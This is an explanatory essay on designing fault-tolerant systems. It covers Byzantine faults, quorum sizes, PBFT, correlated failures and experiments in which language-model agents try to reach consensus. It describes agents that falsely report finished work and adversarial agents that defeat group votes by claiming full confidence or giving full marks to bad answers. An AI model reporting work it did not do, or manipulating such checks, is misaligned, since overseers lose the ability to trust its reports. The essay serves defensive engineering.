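# Designing systems for components that lie rather than crash

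## Fault models: stopping, omitting and behaving arbitrarily

Fault tolerance is the engineering of systems that must keep working after some of their parts fail. These parts, or components, can be processors, servers, programs or AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task). Here, a component is anything that acts and then reports to others on what it did. No design survives every conceivable failure, so engineers start from a fault model, a statement of what a failed component may do. Any guarantee about the system holds only if components fail in the ways the model allows. Designers have traditionally proved a system correct for one specific fault model, as Gärtner (1999) observes in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*.

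For example, an inspection program in a warehouse might control a camera, a scale and a robot arm. A supervisor in another building orders it over the network to inspect 100 items in order and report back. The supervisor can learn what happens in the warehouse only through messages. If all goes well, the supervisor receives the message "all inspected".

If the program instead crashes after item 36, the supervisor never gets a message. If the program works properly but its network card drops some outgoing messages, the supervisor may also get nothing, even though all 100 items were inspected. In that case, a second request might well bring an answer. If the program stops inspecting after item 36 but still sends "all inspected", the supervisor in the other building can't distinguish this from a day when all 100 items were inspected.

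### From fail-stop to Byzantine

The mildest fault in the standard classification is the fail-stop fault: the component stops for good, and others can reliably detect that it has. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on a processor that halts after any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, spelled this out as three properties:

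- The processor halts rather than make an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
- Any processor can detect that another has failed, and therefore has halted.
- Part of the processor's storage is stable, meaning that no failure affects its contents and every other processor can always read it.

With these properties, the warehouse can recover easily. When the inspection program halts, a spare program detects the halt, reads "36 done" from stable storage and starts on item 37. Schneider said that real processors have none of the three properties, and that most are not even good approximations.

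In a crash fault, a component stops for good, but others may be unable to tell that it has. In an omission fault, the component keeps running but fails to send or receive some messages. For example, a warehouse program might fail to send its inspection report (a send omission), or it might never receive the order to inspect and carry on as if nobody had sent it (a receive omission). A timing fault is a correct response given too early or too late.

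The Byzantine fault is the most general fault model, in which a component may do anything, including send false or contradictory messages. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, which posed the problem as a story about Byzantine generals who must agree whether to attack or retreat while traitors among them pass false messages.

The model came out of work on aircraft hardware, although the story suggests malice. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (Wensley and colleagues, 1978) describes a flight computer called SIFT. Earlier research had mostly considered single wires stuck permanently at one or zero. The SIFT engineers thought this useless for the integrated circuits of their day, whose failures could be very complex and affect a unit in subtle ways. So they made no assumptions about failure modes and distinguished only between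 failed and nonfailed units. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) explains that the designers could ignore a misbehaviour of a faulty clock only if they could prove it sufficiently improbable. They ended up assuming nothing about what a faulty clock would do.

Barborak and colleagues also place two classes between timing faults and fully Byzantine ones. A component with an incorrect computation fault produces a wrong result from correct inputs, but every observer sees the same wrong result. A component with an authenticated Byzantine fault can behave arbitrarily, except that it cannot alter a signed message without others noticing.

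### Why the classes nest

Walter and Suri's *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems* reproduces a picture of the main fault classes as layers of an onion, with fail-stop at the core and arbitrary (Byzantine) behaviour on the outside. A crashed component omits every message from some moment on, so a crash is a special case of omission. Lindsey Kuper's April 2020 lecture describes an omitted reply as one that comes infinitely late, which makes omission a special case of a timing fault. The Byzantine class includes every fault by definition.

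Fail-stop is a special case of the crash model, even though it looks like a crash with something added. In both models the failed component stops. Fail-stop also lets the other components reliably detect that it has stopped, but a design made for crash faults doesn't use that information, so it works under fail-stop too.

A design that survives up to f faulty components of one class therefore also survives up to f of any narrower class it contains, but not necessarily of a broader class. For example, a spare program that waits for a component to announce that it has halted will wait forever if the component crashes without an announcement.

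Gärtner gives a more exact way to say all this, which treats a fault as an unwanted but possible change of state. To model a crash, add a variable *up* to the program, initially true, let every normal action require that *up* be true, and add one extra action that sets it to false. A fault class is then a set of such extra actions. Let P be the condition that describes normal operation. A program tolerates a fault class if there is some wider condition T such that:

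1. whenever P holds, T holds;
2. neither the program's own actions nor the fault actions ever lead out of T;
3. from any state in T, the program's own actions alone eventually lead back to P.

In the warehouse example, *k* is the number of items the program has actually inspected, *c* is the count it keeps in memory, and P is the condition *c* = *k*. The first fault resets *c* to zero. The program starts again at item 1 and re-inspects items until *c* catches up with *k*, after which the two rise together. Here T is *c* ≤ *k*, all three requirements hold, and the program tolerates the fault without any added mechanism.

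A fault can also push *c* up. Flipping one bit changes 36 (0100100 in binary) to 100 (1100100). The program then reads *c* as 100, sends "all inspected" and finishes. T would have to include the state *c* = 100, *k* = 36, and no normal action leads from there back to P, because the program's only record of *k* was *c*. Recovery needs some information about *k* that doesn't come from *c*.

### Why a weaker assumption costs more

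Engineers call an assumption about faults weak when it rules out few behaviours. "A failed component stops, and the others can detect it" is a strong assumption, and "a failed component may do anything" is the weakest possible one. A defence must handle every behaviour the assumption allows, so it needs more resources as the assumption weakens.

The system needs more safeguards as more kinds of fault become possible. If only fail-stop faults can happen, a spare program is enough. If the program can crash without announcement, the supervisor also needs a rule for how long to wait before assuming a crash. With omission faults, silence may mean only a lost message, so the supervisor must repeat the order, and the program must recognise the repeat or it will inspect everything twice. With timing faults, answers can also arrive late. Monday's report may arrive after the supervisor has sent Tuesday's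 order, and unless each order carries a number, the supervisor will mistake Monday's "all inspected" for Tuesday's.

Under all the milder fault models, the supervisor can at least trust a report that responds to the current order. Under Byzantine faults, such a report is not evidence by itself, so the supervisor needs another source, such as additional inspection programs that vote on the result. Tolerating each Byzantine fault takes more of these programs than tolerating a milder one.

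Barborak and colleagues describe the usual worst case in this literature as faulty processors that collude with complete knowledge of the system's state. They call this the safest way to model a real system, but also resource-intensive. Defence is possible only if this adversary has limits, and they list four from earlier work: the adversary controls fewer than a third of the processors, cannot interfere with the communication links, cannot predict random events, and must keep to the system's timing.

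Walter and Suri object that designers tend to pick one of two extremes. Some assume that all faults are permanent and easy to detect, which is too optimistic. Others assume that every fault is malicious, and so use complex protocols that only a small portion of the faults require. Walter and Suri propose combining fault classes and specifying how many faults of each severity a system must survive at once. This makes sense where people have long experience of how a component fails. Where they don't, the SIFT argument looks stronger, because assuming too little about how components fail only wastes money, while assuming too much voids the guarantee, and nobody may notice until an excluded fault occurs.

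### Silence and delay

How long to wait for an answer before concluding that something has failed depends on the network. A synchronous system has known upper bounds on how long a message takes and how long a component needs for each step. If a message takes at most *d* seconds and the inspection program needs at most *p* seconds to answer a status request, an answer arrives within 2*d* + *p* seconds unless something has failed. If the links lose no messages and crashes are the only possible fault, silence beyond that limit proves a crash. Abhishek Chandra, in the course slides *CSCI 5105*, also bases fail-stop detection on reliable links and bounded delays.

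In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) define an asynchronous system as one with no limit on message delay, clock drift or the time a step takes. They regard the model as realistic because unexpected workloads can make delays exceed any limit a designer picked in advance.

In such a system nobody can tell a slow component from a dead one. The warehouse program may have died at item 36, or it may be alive while the network delays its messages by an hour. During that hour the supervisor receives the same messages in either case, so any rule it follows must give the same verdict. A rule that declares the program dead within the hour is wrong if the program is alive. A two-hour wait has the same flaw, because the delay could be three hours. Only a rule that never declares anything dead avoids all false alarms, but with that rule the supervisor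 never detects a real death.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of processes (running programs) will agree on a single bit if even one of them may die unannounced. They assumed a network that delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but with no limit on delay. Their proof shows that at least one starting position leaves both outcomes open, and that an unlucky order of deliveries can then keep both open forever. No process dies in the history they construct, but the protocol still fails to reach a decision because it has to allow for the possibility that one has died.

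The same difficulty separates crash faults from fail-stop faults. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) reduces fail-stop detection to two requirements: every survivor eventually detects every crash, and no component detects a crash that did not happen. The paper proves that no asynchronous system can meet both, so a design that assumes fail-stop components also makes an assumption about the network.

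In practice, engineers rely on suspicion. In one scheme that Chandra and Toueg describe, every process regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. A process that waits too long for such a message adds the sender to a list of suspects. If the message arrives later, the process removes the sender from the list and allows it more time in future. In a fully asynchronous system, the false suspicions may never end. Many real networks are closer to what theorists call partially synchronous, with delays that stay within bounds for long stretches, and there the timeouts eventually grow long enough to prevent false suspicions. Chandra and Toueg also design their algorithms so that a false suspicion can delay a decision but can't make two processes decide differently. A system called Isis, which they mention in a footnote, took the rougher approach of making every suspicion true by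 forcing the suspected process to crash.

Timeouts only ever catch silence or lateness, though. The inspection program that quits at item 36 and sends "all inspected" is perfectly punctual.

### Five kinds of false report

Reports can be false in different ways, and a method that catches one kind of false report may miss another. The table lists five kinds, with an accidental cause for each in the right-hand column.

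| Kind of false report | In the warehouse | A hardware fault that could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricating an action | The report lists inspections of items 37 to 100, which never took place | One flipped bit changes the count from 36 to 100 |
| Leaving out an action | The robot arm dropped item 12, and the report has no line about it | A failed disk write loses the line |
| Altering an action | The program weighed item 20 once, and the report gives three weighings | One flipped bit changes the stored 1 to 3 |
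| Equivocating | The supervisor receives "100 passed" and an auditor receives "97 passed" | A memory cell changes its value between the two transmissions |
| Misstating an outside fact | The program did inspect item 30 and reports it sound, but the item has a crack | A damaged camera sensor hides the crack |

The Byzantine model allows all five kinds, in any combination. An omission fault allows none of them, despite the similar name. It stops a message from getting through, whereas a report with a missing line arrives as a complete message and on time. The incorrect computation class allows every kind except equivocation, which means telling different parties different things when all should hear the same. By definition, all observers of a fault in this class see the same wrong result, so a fault that involves equivocation is Byzantine instead.

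This kind of fault, in which a component sends different values to different receivers, is also the hardest of the five for a single receiver to notice. Walter and Suri give an example in which a component should send the value 50, and receivers accept anything from 0 to 100. The faulty component sends 30 to one receiver and 70 to another. Both values look plausible, so the receivers detect the fault only when they compare what they got. Schneider had to guard against the same thing in a design for ordinary processors, where a faulty process might send different write requests to two storage processes and leave them with inconsistent copies. Barborak and colleagues point out that private links between pairs of components make this possible. On a shared line that every component hears, a faulty component has much less opportunity to send conflicting messages.

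Accidents can produce any of the five, but some false reports are much less likely to arise by accident than others. The flipped bit gives a total of 100 when only 36 inspections were recorded, and a supervisor who asks for the weight of item 80 will find nothing there. Random damage will practically never create 64 invented inspections, each with a time, a weight and a photograph that fit together. The Byzantine model ignores this difference because it assigns no probabilities to behaviours. It also ignores what a component might gain from a false report.

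### Hashes and signatures

A hash, a short fingerprint of data, is one of two cryptographic tools used in nearly every defence against false reports. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same result, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches. If the inspection program sends the supervisor a hash of its records every evening, the supervisor can check months later whether the records have changed, without having stored a copy. A simple checksum also detects accidental damage, and Barborak and colleagues accept that it can be enough where components fail only in limited ways, but anybody can construct different data to fit a checksum. A hash cannot show whether the records were true in the first place, because a false entry such as "all inspected" can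 be hashed like any other.

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. Barborak and colleagues state three conditions for a signed message: nobody can forge the signature of a fault-free component, any corruption of the message is detectable, and any other component can verify the signature. A component that passes on signed messages from others therefore can't change them unnoticed. Signatures also make equivocation provable. If the supervisor and the auditor find that they hold different signed totals for the same day, they can show both to a third party, and the program's operator can't claim that one of them made a total up. The program can still sign two different totals, however, or sign a single false one and send it to everybody.

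## Outvoting faulty components

Authentication doesn't catch a program that signs a false total and sends it to everybody. The oldest remedy is to have several components do the same work and take the answer that most of them give. Suppose three inspection programs add up the weight of a pallet. Two get 412 kg, and the third gets 156 kg because of a flipped bit. The supervisor takes the majority answer without having to know which program failed or why. To outvote f wrong answers, there must be at least f + 1 right ones, so plain voting takes 2f + 1 components.

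Majority voting works only if all the correct programs give the same answer, so they must start from the same input. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, point out that any single input comes from a single physical component, which may be faulty. If a broken scale sends 4 kg to one program, 5 kg to another and 6 kg to a third, three correct programs will compute three different totals, and there will be no majority. Connecting all three programs to the same wire doesn't solve this, because a faulty scale can put a marginal voltage on the wire that some programs read as 0 and others as 1.

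So before they vote on results, the programs have to agree on what the scale sent. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions, which they call interactive consistency:

- All correct receivers use the same value.
- If the sender is correct, they use the value it sent.

### Why three components are not enough

Take one scale and two programs, A and B, and suppose that any one of the three may be faulty. The scale sends "heavy" or "light" to both programs, which then tell each other what they received. Nobody signs anything. Now compare two situations:

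| | The scale sends A | The scale sends B | B tells A that it received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is faulty | heavy | heavy | light |
| The scale is faulty | heavy | light | light |

A receives "heavy" from the scale and "light" from B in both situations, so it must act the same way in both. When B is faulty, the scale is correct, and A must use "heavy" to meet the second condition. A must therefore also use "heavy" when the scale is faulty. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that B must use "light" whenever the scale sends it "light", whatever A reports. So when the scale is faulty, A uses "heavy" and B uses "light", which breaks the first condition.

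Asking B to repeat or explain itself doesn't help A, because a faulty B can keep sending whatever a correct B would have sent after receiving "light". Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. For a rigorous proof, they refer to their own 1980 paper.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a method let six components tolerate two faulty ones. Three machines could then each simulate two of the six. A single faulty machine would corrupt at most two simulated components, which the method tolerates, so three machines would survive one fault. That is impossible, so tolerating two faults takes at least seven components, and tolerating f faults takes at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues show that the same bound applies to approximate agreement, where generals only need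 to attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Four components, message by message

With a third program, C, the group has four components and can tolerate one fault. The algorithm takes nine messages:

1. The scale sends its value to A, B and C (three messages).
2. Each program passes on the value it received to the other two (six messages).
3. Each program now holds three values, one from the scale and two from the other programs, and uses the majority. If there is no majority, it uses a default fixed in advance, such as "light". A missing message also counts as "light".

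If C is faulty and the scale sends "heavy", A receives "heavy" from both the scale and B and an arbitrary value from C, so the majority is "heavy". B reaches the same result, so both conditions hold.

If the scale is faulty, all three programs are correct. Say it sends "heavy" to A and "light" to B and C. The programs pass these values on unchanged, so each has one "heavy" and two "light", and all three use "light". If the scale had sent three different weights, each program would have the same three weights, find no majority and fall back on the same default.

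The algorithm assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. The last assumption requires a limit on delays, because without one the receiver can't tell a missing message from a late one.

With more faults, the components that pass values on may also send different values to different receivers. The components must therefore repeat the whole procedure for each relayed value, with one fewer fault to tolerate, so the number of messages grows quickly. Seven components that tolerate two faults exchange 156 messages to agree on one value, and ten components that tolerate three exchange 3,609. In a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credits Shostak with the original four-processor algorithm and Pease with generalising it.

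### What signatures change

The three-component proof depends on B being able to misquote the scale. If the scale signs its messages, B can only pass on values that the scale signed. When B is faulty, A therefore sees only one signed value, "heavy", and uses it. When the scale is faulty and has signed both values, A and B show each other what they received, so both hold the same pair of signed values and apply the same fixed rule, such as using the default. The two conflicting signed values also prove to them that the scale is faulty.

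The exchange needs more rounds to tolerate more faults. A faulty component could hold back a conflicting signed value and then send it to just one program, too late for that program to pass it on. In the signed algorithm of Lamport and colleagues, which runs for f + 1 rounds to tolerate f faults, every program adds its signature to each new value and passes it on. A value that first reaches a program in the final round carries f + 1 signatures. At least one of these belongs to a correct component, which has already sent the value to all the others.

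This works for any number of faulty components, but it still assumes a limit on delays.

### Quorums when messages may be slow

If there is no limit on how long an answer can take, a group of n components has to act after n − f answers, because up to f components may never answer. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, derive the necessary group size from this. The f components that didn't answer may be correct but slow, and f of those that did may be faulty. That leaves only n − 2f correct answers, which must outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f, even if messages are signed.

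With n = 3f + 1, the group acts on 2f + 1 answers. A set of this size is called a quorum. Any two quorums share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

components. At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is correct. A correct component never endorses two conflicting values for the same decision, so two conflicting values can't both get a quorum. With four components and quorums of three, any two quorums have at least two members in common. Three components with quorums of two might have only the faulty one in common, and it could endorse both values.

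Tolerating crash faults requires a smaller overlap. Any two majorities of f + 1 out of 2f + 1 components share at least one member, and one is enough because a component that can only crash never gives a false answer.

| Fault model | Network assumption | Components needed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail-stop | Others can reliably detect a stop, which in practice takes bounded delays and reliable links | f + 1 | One survivor can carry on |
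| Crash | No limit on delays for safety, but messages must eventually arrive in reasonable time for progress | 2f + 1 | Two majorities share a member |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | Bounded delays | 3f + 1 | With fewer, a correct receiver can't tell a faulty sender from a faulty relay |
| Byzantine, signed messages | Bounded delays | f + 2 to agree on what one component sent, 2f + 1 to outvote false results | Nobody can misquote a signed message |
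| Byzantine, signed messages | As for crash faults | 3f + 1 | Two quorums share a correct member |

A system can handle Byzantine faults with fewer components if it has a mechanism that prevents equivocation, such as trusted counters, or if it only has to detect the faults.

Designers sometimes choose the number of components using the wrong fault model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents vote on each step of a task. It treats wrong answers as crash faults because they are not adversarial, and so uses 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f faults, as the crash-tolerant protocols Paxos and Raft do. But a wrong answer counts as a vote, whereas a crashed component sends nothing, and Paxos and Raft don't check whether what they replicate is true. A plain majority vote does still need 2f + 1 agents, provided that a trusted program collects all the answers and no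 more than f are wrong.

### PBFT

Castro and Liskov turned the quorum arithmetic into a working protocol, known as PBFT. It keeps copies of a service, called replicas, on 3f + 1 machines, and makes all correct replicas carry out the same requests in the same order. The replicas must start in the same state and be deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same state always gives the same result. They then stay identical. One replica, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. With four replicas, a request to write to a file goes as follows:

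1. **Request.** The client sends the request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a number, say 58, and sends the number and a hash of the request to the three backups.
3. **Prepare.** A backup that hasn't already accepted a different request as number 58 tells all other replicas that it accepts this one. A replica regards the request as prepared once it holds the primary's message and matching messages from two backups (2f in general).
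4. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the request tells the others so. Once a replica has three such messages (2f + 1), possibly including its own, it carries out the request as soon as it has finished all lower-numbered ones.
5. **Reply.** Each replica sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result once two replicas (f + 1) have sent the same one. At least one of the two is correct.

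The prepare step guards against a primary that equivocates. If the primary gives number 58 to two different requests, each request needs support from three of the four replicas. Any two groups of three would share a correct replica, which supports only one request per number, so the two requests can't both get enough support.

The commit step is needed in case the primary fails and another replica takes over. A replica that has prepared request 58 has no evidence that the others have too, and if they haven't, a new primary might give number 58 to a different request. After three commit messages, at least two correct replicas have prepared the request. Any three replicas that a new primary consults include at least one of those two, so the number stays assigned to the same request.

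Long delays can stall PBFT, but they can't make correct replicas execute different sequences of requests. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which shows that progress can't be guaranteed in a network with no limit on delay.

The overhead of replication depends on what it is compared with. When all four replicas work, a write takes 29 messages, compared with two for a single server. Castro and Liskov found that an operation that does nothing took 3.35 milliseconds, 309% longer than the 0.82 milliseconds it took without replication. They also built a replicated file server and tested it with a benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling files. The benchmark took 64.48 seconds, 26% longer than on the same server without replication (51.07 seconds) and only 3% longer than on the standard file server of the day (62.52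 seconds).

"Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance" argues that PBFT is practical by reporting that a file server replicated with it ran only 3% slower than a standard server. But the standard server wrote changes to disk before replying, while the replicated one relied on its copies instead. The paper also reports a 26% slowdown relative to the same server without replication, which better measures the effect of fault tolerance on speed. Both figures come from runs with a working primary, and neither includes the price of three extra machines.

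### When components fail together

All of these counts assume that no more than f components fail at once. Castro and Liskov assume independent failures, and recommend that each replica run different code on a different operating system and have its own administrator and root password. If four replicas run the same program, a request that triggers a bug will produce four identical wrong answers, and the client will accept them.

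Even a small amount of dependence between failures matters. If each of three programs fails on one input in 100, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If a tenth of each program's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail together, the rate rises to about 12 in 10,000.

N-version programming is meant to make software failures independent by having separate teams write programs to the same specification. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether it does. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests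 wouldn't filter out the same bugs from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Chance can't plausibly explain this. Even if every program had failed independently on 1 input in 100, the chance of eight failing together at least once in the million tests would have been less than 1 in 4,000.

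Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people who work separately on a hard problem still tend to have trouble with the same parts of it. When they asked the programmers what had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it. The programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, which is a reasonable objection to the experiment. Professionals might make fewer mistakes, but it's not clear why their mistakes would be less likely to coincide. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce correlated failures.

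Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the reliability the most critical systems need. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, testers should expect to wait about 114,000 years to see one failure.

Diverse versions can still be useful. Knight and Leveson themselves concluded that N-version programming needs care and that reliability estimates must include dependent errors. Cost used to be the other big obstacle, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply. Those versions may not be independent, though, particularly if the same model writes them all.

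Using models from different companies may not be enough. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) had some agents answer exam questions and others, the evaluators, score the answers. For one question, the paper lists the scores from eight honest evaluators: two models from Anthropic, one from Google, three from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. One wrong answer got a combined score of 83.0, while one correct answer got 55.6. Six of the eight evaluators scored the wrong answer higher and the other two scored them equally, so adding more evaluators of this kind would not have helped.

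A single question isn't enough to estimate a rate. The evaluators scored the reasoning as well as the result, so the correct answer may have come with a poor explanation. But we would expect this pattern if language models and the students find the same things difficult.

### Language-model agents in Byzantine games

Several groups have tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement when some of them are faulty. In the simplest version, the agents only have to agree on a number, and they have no preference for any particular one.

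Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents different starting numbers between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a justification, saw the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers. With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

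They then took a group of eight honest agents and added one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement. Even one made the success rate collapse. The honest agents usually failed because they ran out of time, and rarely because they settled on a bad number.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether an old technique could fix this. They used 15 honest agents, running a small Llama model, and a growing number of Byzantine agents that pushed towards very high or very low numbers. Agreement often failed even when the group had at least 3f + 1 members. They then added a filter to each honest agent's input, which removes the f lowest and f highest numbers before the rest reach the model. If f is 2 and the proposals are 0, 20, 22, 23, 25, 27 and 49, the agent receives only 22, 23 and 25. With at most f faulty agents, every number that remains lies within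 the range of the honest proposals.

With the filter, agreement rose to about 100%. In one comparison with two Byzantine agents and a high randomness setting, the agents agreed in all 10 runs with the filter, up from none without it. The filter also raised success from 60% to 100% when no agents were faulty, and it still worked when more than a third of them were.

That last result doesn't refute the theory, as Anand and Pappas explain. The bound means that some adversary can defeat the group, and theirs was a weak one that went to the extremes and didn't know about the filter. It probably also mattered that each agent in this experiment broadcast one number to everybody, which rules out equivocation, the behaviour that makes three components too few. Berdoz and colleagues also ruled out equivocation explicitly. Both experiments used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the failure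 rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Other experiments, on questions with a right answer, have produced bolder claims. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that a group of seven agents can tolerate six Byzantine members, far beyond the classical limit of two. In their method, CP-WBFT, agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the best configuration, average accuracy rose from 14% to 100%.

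But the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models with ordinary prompts. They tried to answer correctly, and the method measured their actual confidence. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones didn't. The experiment therefore shows that a group can sometimes find its one competent member, but not that it can tolerate six members that may do anything.

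Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, dropped the assumption that agents report their confidence honestly. Their adversarial agents gave answers from a weak model and always reported a confidence of 1.0. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol started with 100% accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, but fell to 10% after exchanging answers with three adversaries under CP-WBFT.

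Lee and colleagues propose that each agent instead ignore reported confidence and score the other answers itself. The agent discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number and only if they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the honest agents ended at 93%, much better than 10%, but they would have done better still without communicating. Seven agents over six rounds also need 91 model calls instead of seven. The method depends on agents recognising correct answers, and an overconfident agent may discard the answers that could have corrected it.

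Jo and Park combine scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores. On the exam question above, eight honest evaluators withstood up to six malicious ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the others. With seven malicious evaluators, the bad answer won, even though honest evaluators were still in the majority.

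### Components whose outputs vary

Some researchers conclude that the classical theory doesn't fit language models. Zheng and colleagues argue that traditional protocols depend on deterministic verification and treat answers as either right or wrong. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that an agent can produce different reasoning from the same input and still be correct, so a deviating agent is not necessarily Byzantine.

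Voting on raw outputs can fail even when the agents are correct. Two correct agents might describe the damage to item 30 as "hairline crack on the left" and "thin crack, left side". A PBFT client that waits for identical results would not get them.

Quorum arithmetic depends only on the number of components, not on how each one arrived at the value it sends. It does require correct components to follow the protocol, for example by never endorsing two values for the same decision. A language model prompted to cooperate may not do this reliably. Anand and Pappas accordingly describe the failures they report as a gap between what prompted models do and what a proper update rule could achieve, not as a contradiction of the theory. The obvious fix is to let ordinary code count the votes, check the signatures and remember past endorsements, and to use the model only to propose a value.

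PBFT already handles one value that varies between replicas, the time of a change to a file. The primary proposes a time, and all replicas derive the recorded time from it by the same rule. If each of four replicas recorded its own time, their states would drift apart because their clocks never agree exactly. A system could treat a model's text the same way, with one agent writing the damage description and the others agreeing on that exact text. The guarantee of agreement would still hold in full, but the text would come from a single component, and the vote would no longer check whether it's true.

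### Actions that only one component performed

The same limit applies to reports about actions. Suppose the warehouse company replaces its supervisor with four replicas that run PBFT. The inspection program quits after item 36 and sends "all inspected". The replicas give the message a number, exchange prepare and commit messages, and all store the same false report. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that a faulty client of a file server can similarly write garbage to a shared file. Their remedy is to control which clients may write, which doesn't help if the faulty client has permission.

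Lamport and colleagues make the same point about sensors. Agreement guarantees only that all processors use the same input, and a faulty device may supply a meaningless one, so they recommend several devices for important inputs. That works for the weight of item 30, because a second scale can weigh it. It doesn't work for something that one component did once, such as moving item 12 with the robot arm, sending an email or deleting a file, because repeating the action wouldn't check what happened the first time. If the arm dropped item 12 and the only program that controlled it left that out of its report, ten more programs could vote on whether the arm dropped it, but the report would be their only evidence.

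## Forcing a faulty component to stop

Another way to deal with a wrong answer is to keep it from leaving the component. A supervisor who gets no report from the inspection program at least knows that something is wrong, and can start a spare program or send a person. To tolerate f faulty components, a system also needs only f + 1 components in total if the faulty ones go silent and others can reliably detect the silence, compared with 3f + 1 if the faulty ones can send false messages.

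It can therefore help to add checks that turn wrong output into no output. Walter and Suri call this fault transformation. In their simplest example, a single machine with no redundancy, every fault is catastrophic. Adding error-detecting codes makes the faults they catch benign.

### Self-checking pairs

In a self-checking pair, two processors do the same computation on the same input, and each compares its result with the other's before the pair sends any output. Suppose such a pair controls the robot arm in the warehouse. Each processor controls one of two switches placed in series on the line to the arm. If either processor sees a mismatch, it opens its switch and the arm gets no more commands. A faulty processor can't keep the line connected, because the healthy one can cut it with its own switch.

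A disagreement between the two processors doesn't show which one is wrong, but that doesn't matter because both stop. Two processors are therefore enough here, while outvoting a wrong answer takes three. If the arm has to keep working, it needs a second pair on standby.

Both halves of a pair must still receive the same input. If they read a marginal voltage differently, a healthy pair will disconnect itself, and a standby pair on the same wire may do the same.

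Engineers measure such a check by its coverage, the chance that it catches a fault before the faulty output leaves. Suppose each processor develops a fault *r* times per hour on average, and coverage is 99%. Either processor can break, so the pair develops faults at a rate of 2*r* and stops about twice as often as a single processor would fail. The comparison misses 1% of these faults, so wrong commands reach the arm at a rate of 0.02*r*. That is a fiftieth of the rate for a single unchecked processor, assuming every fault in that processor produces a wrong command.

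Imperfect coverage also limits what spares can do. Suppose each pair has a 1% chance of a fault during a job, and 1% of faults go undetected. The chance of an undetected fault, which could lead to a wrong command, is then 1 in 10,000. With one spare pair, the chance of running out of working pairs is also about 1 in 10,000. A second spare cuts that to 1 in a million, but adding spares doesn't lower the chance of a wrong command.

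Most undetected faults are those that affect both halves at once, such as a bug in a program that both run. The checking hardware can also break. For example, a switch that has welded shut does no harm until it has to open.

### Failures that stay hidden

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, classifies failures by whether they are dangerous and by whether automatic diagnostics detect them. Take a light curtain, a sensor that must stop the robot arm when a person steps into its reach:

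| | Diagnostics detect it | Diagnostics miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe** | The curtain always signals "person", so the arm stops, and a self-test reports the fault | The curtain always signals "person", so the arm stops, and nobody knows why |
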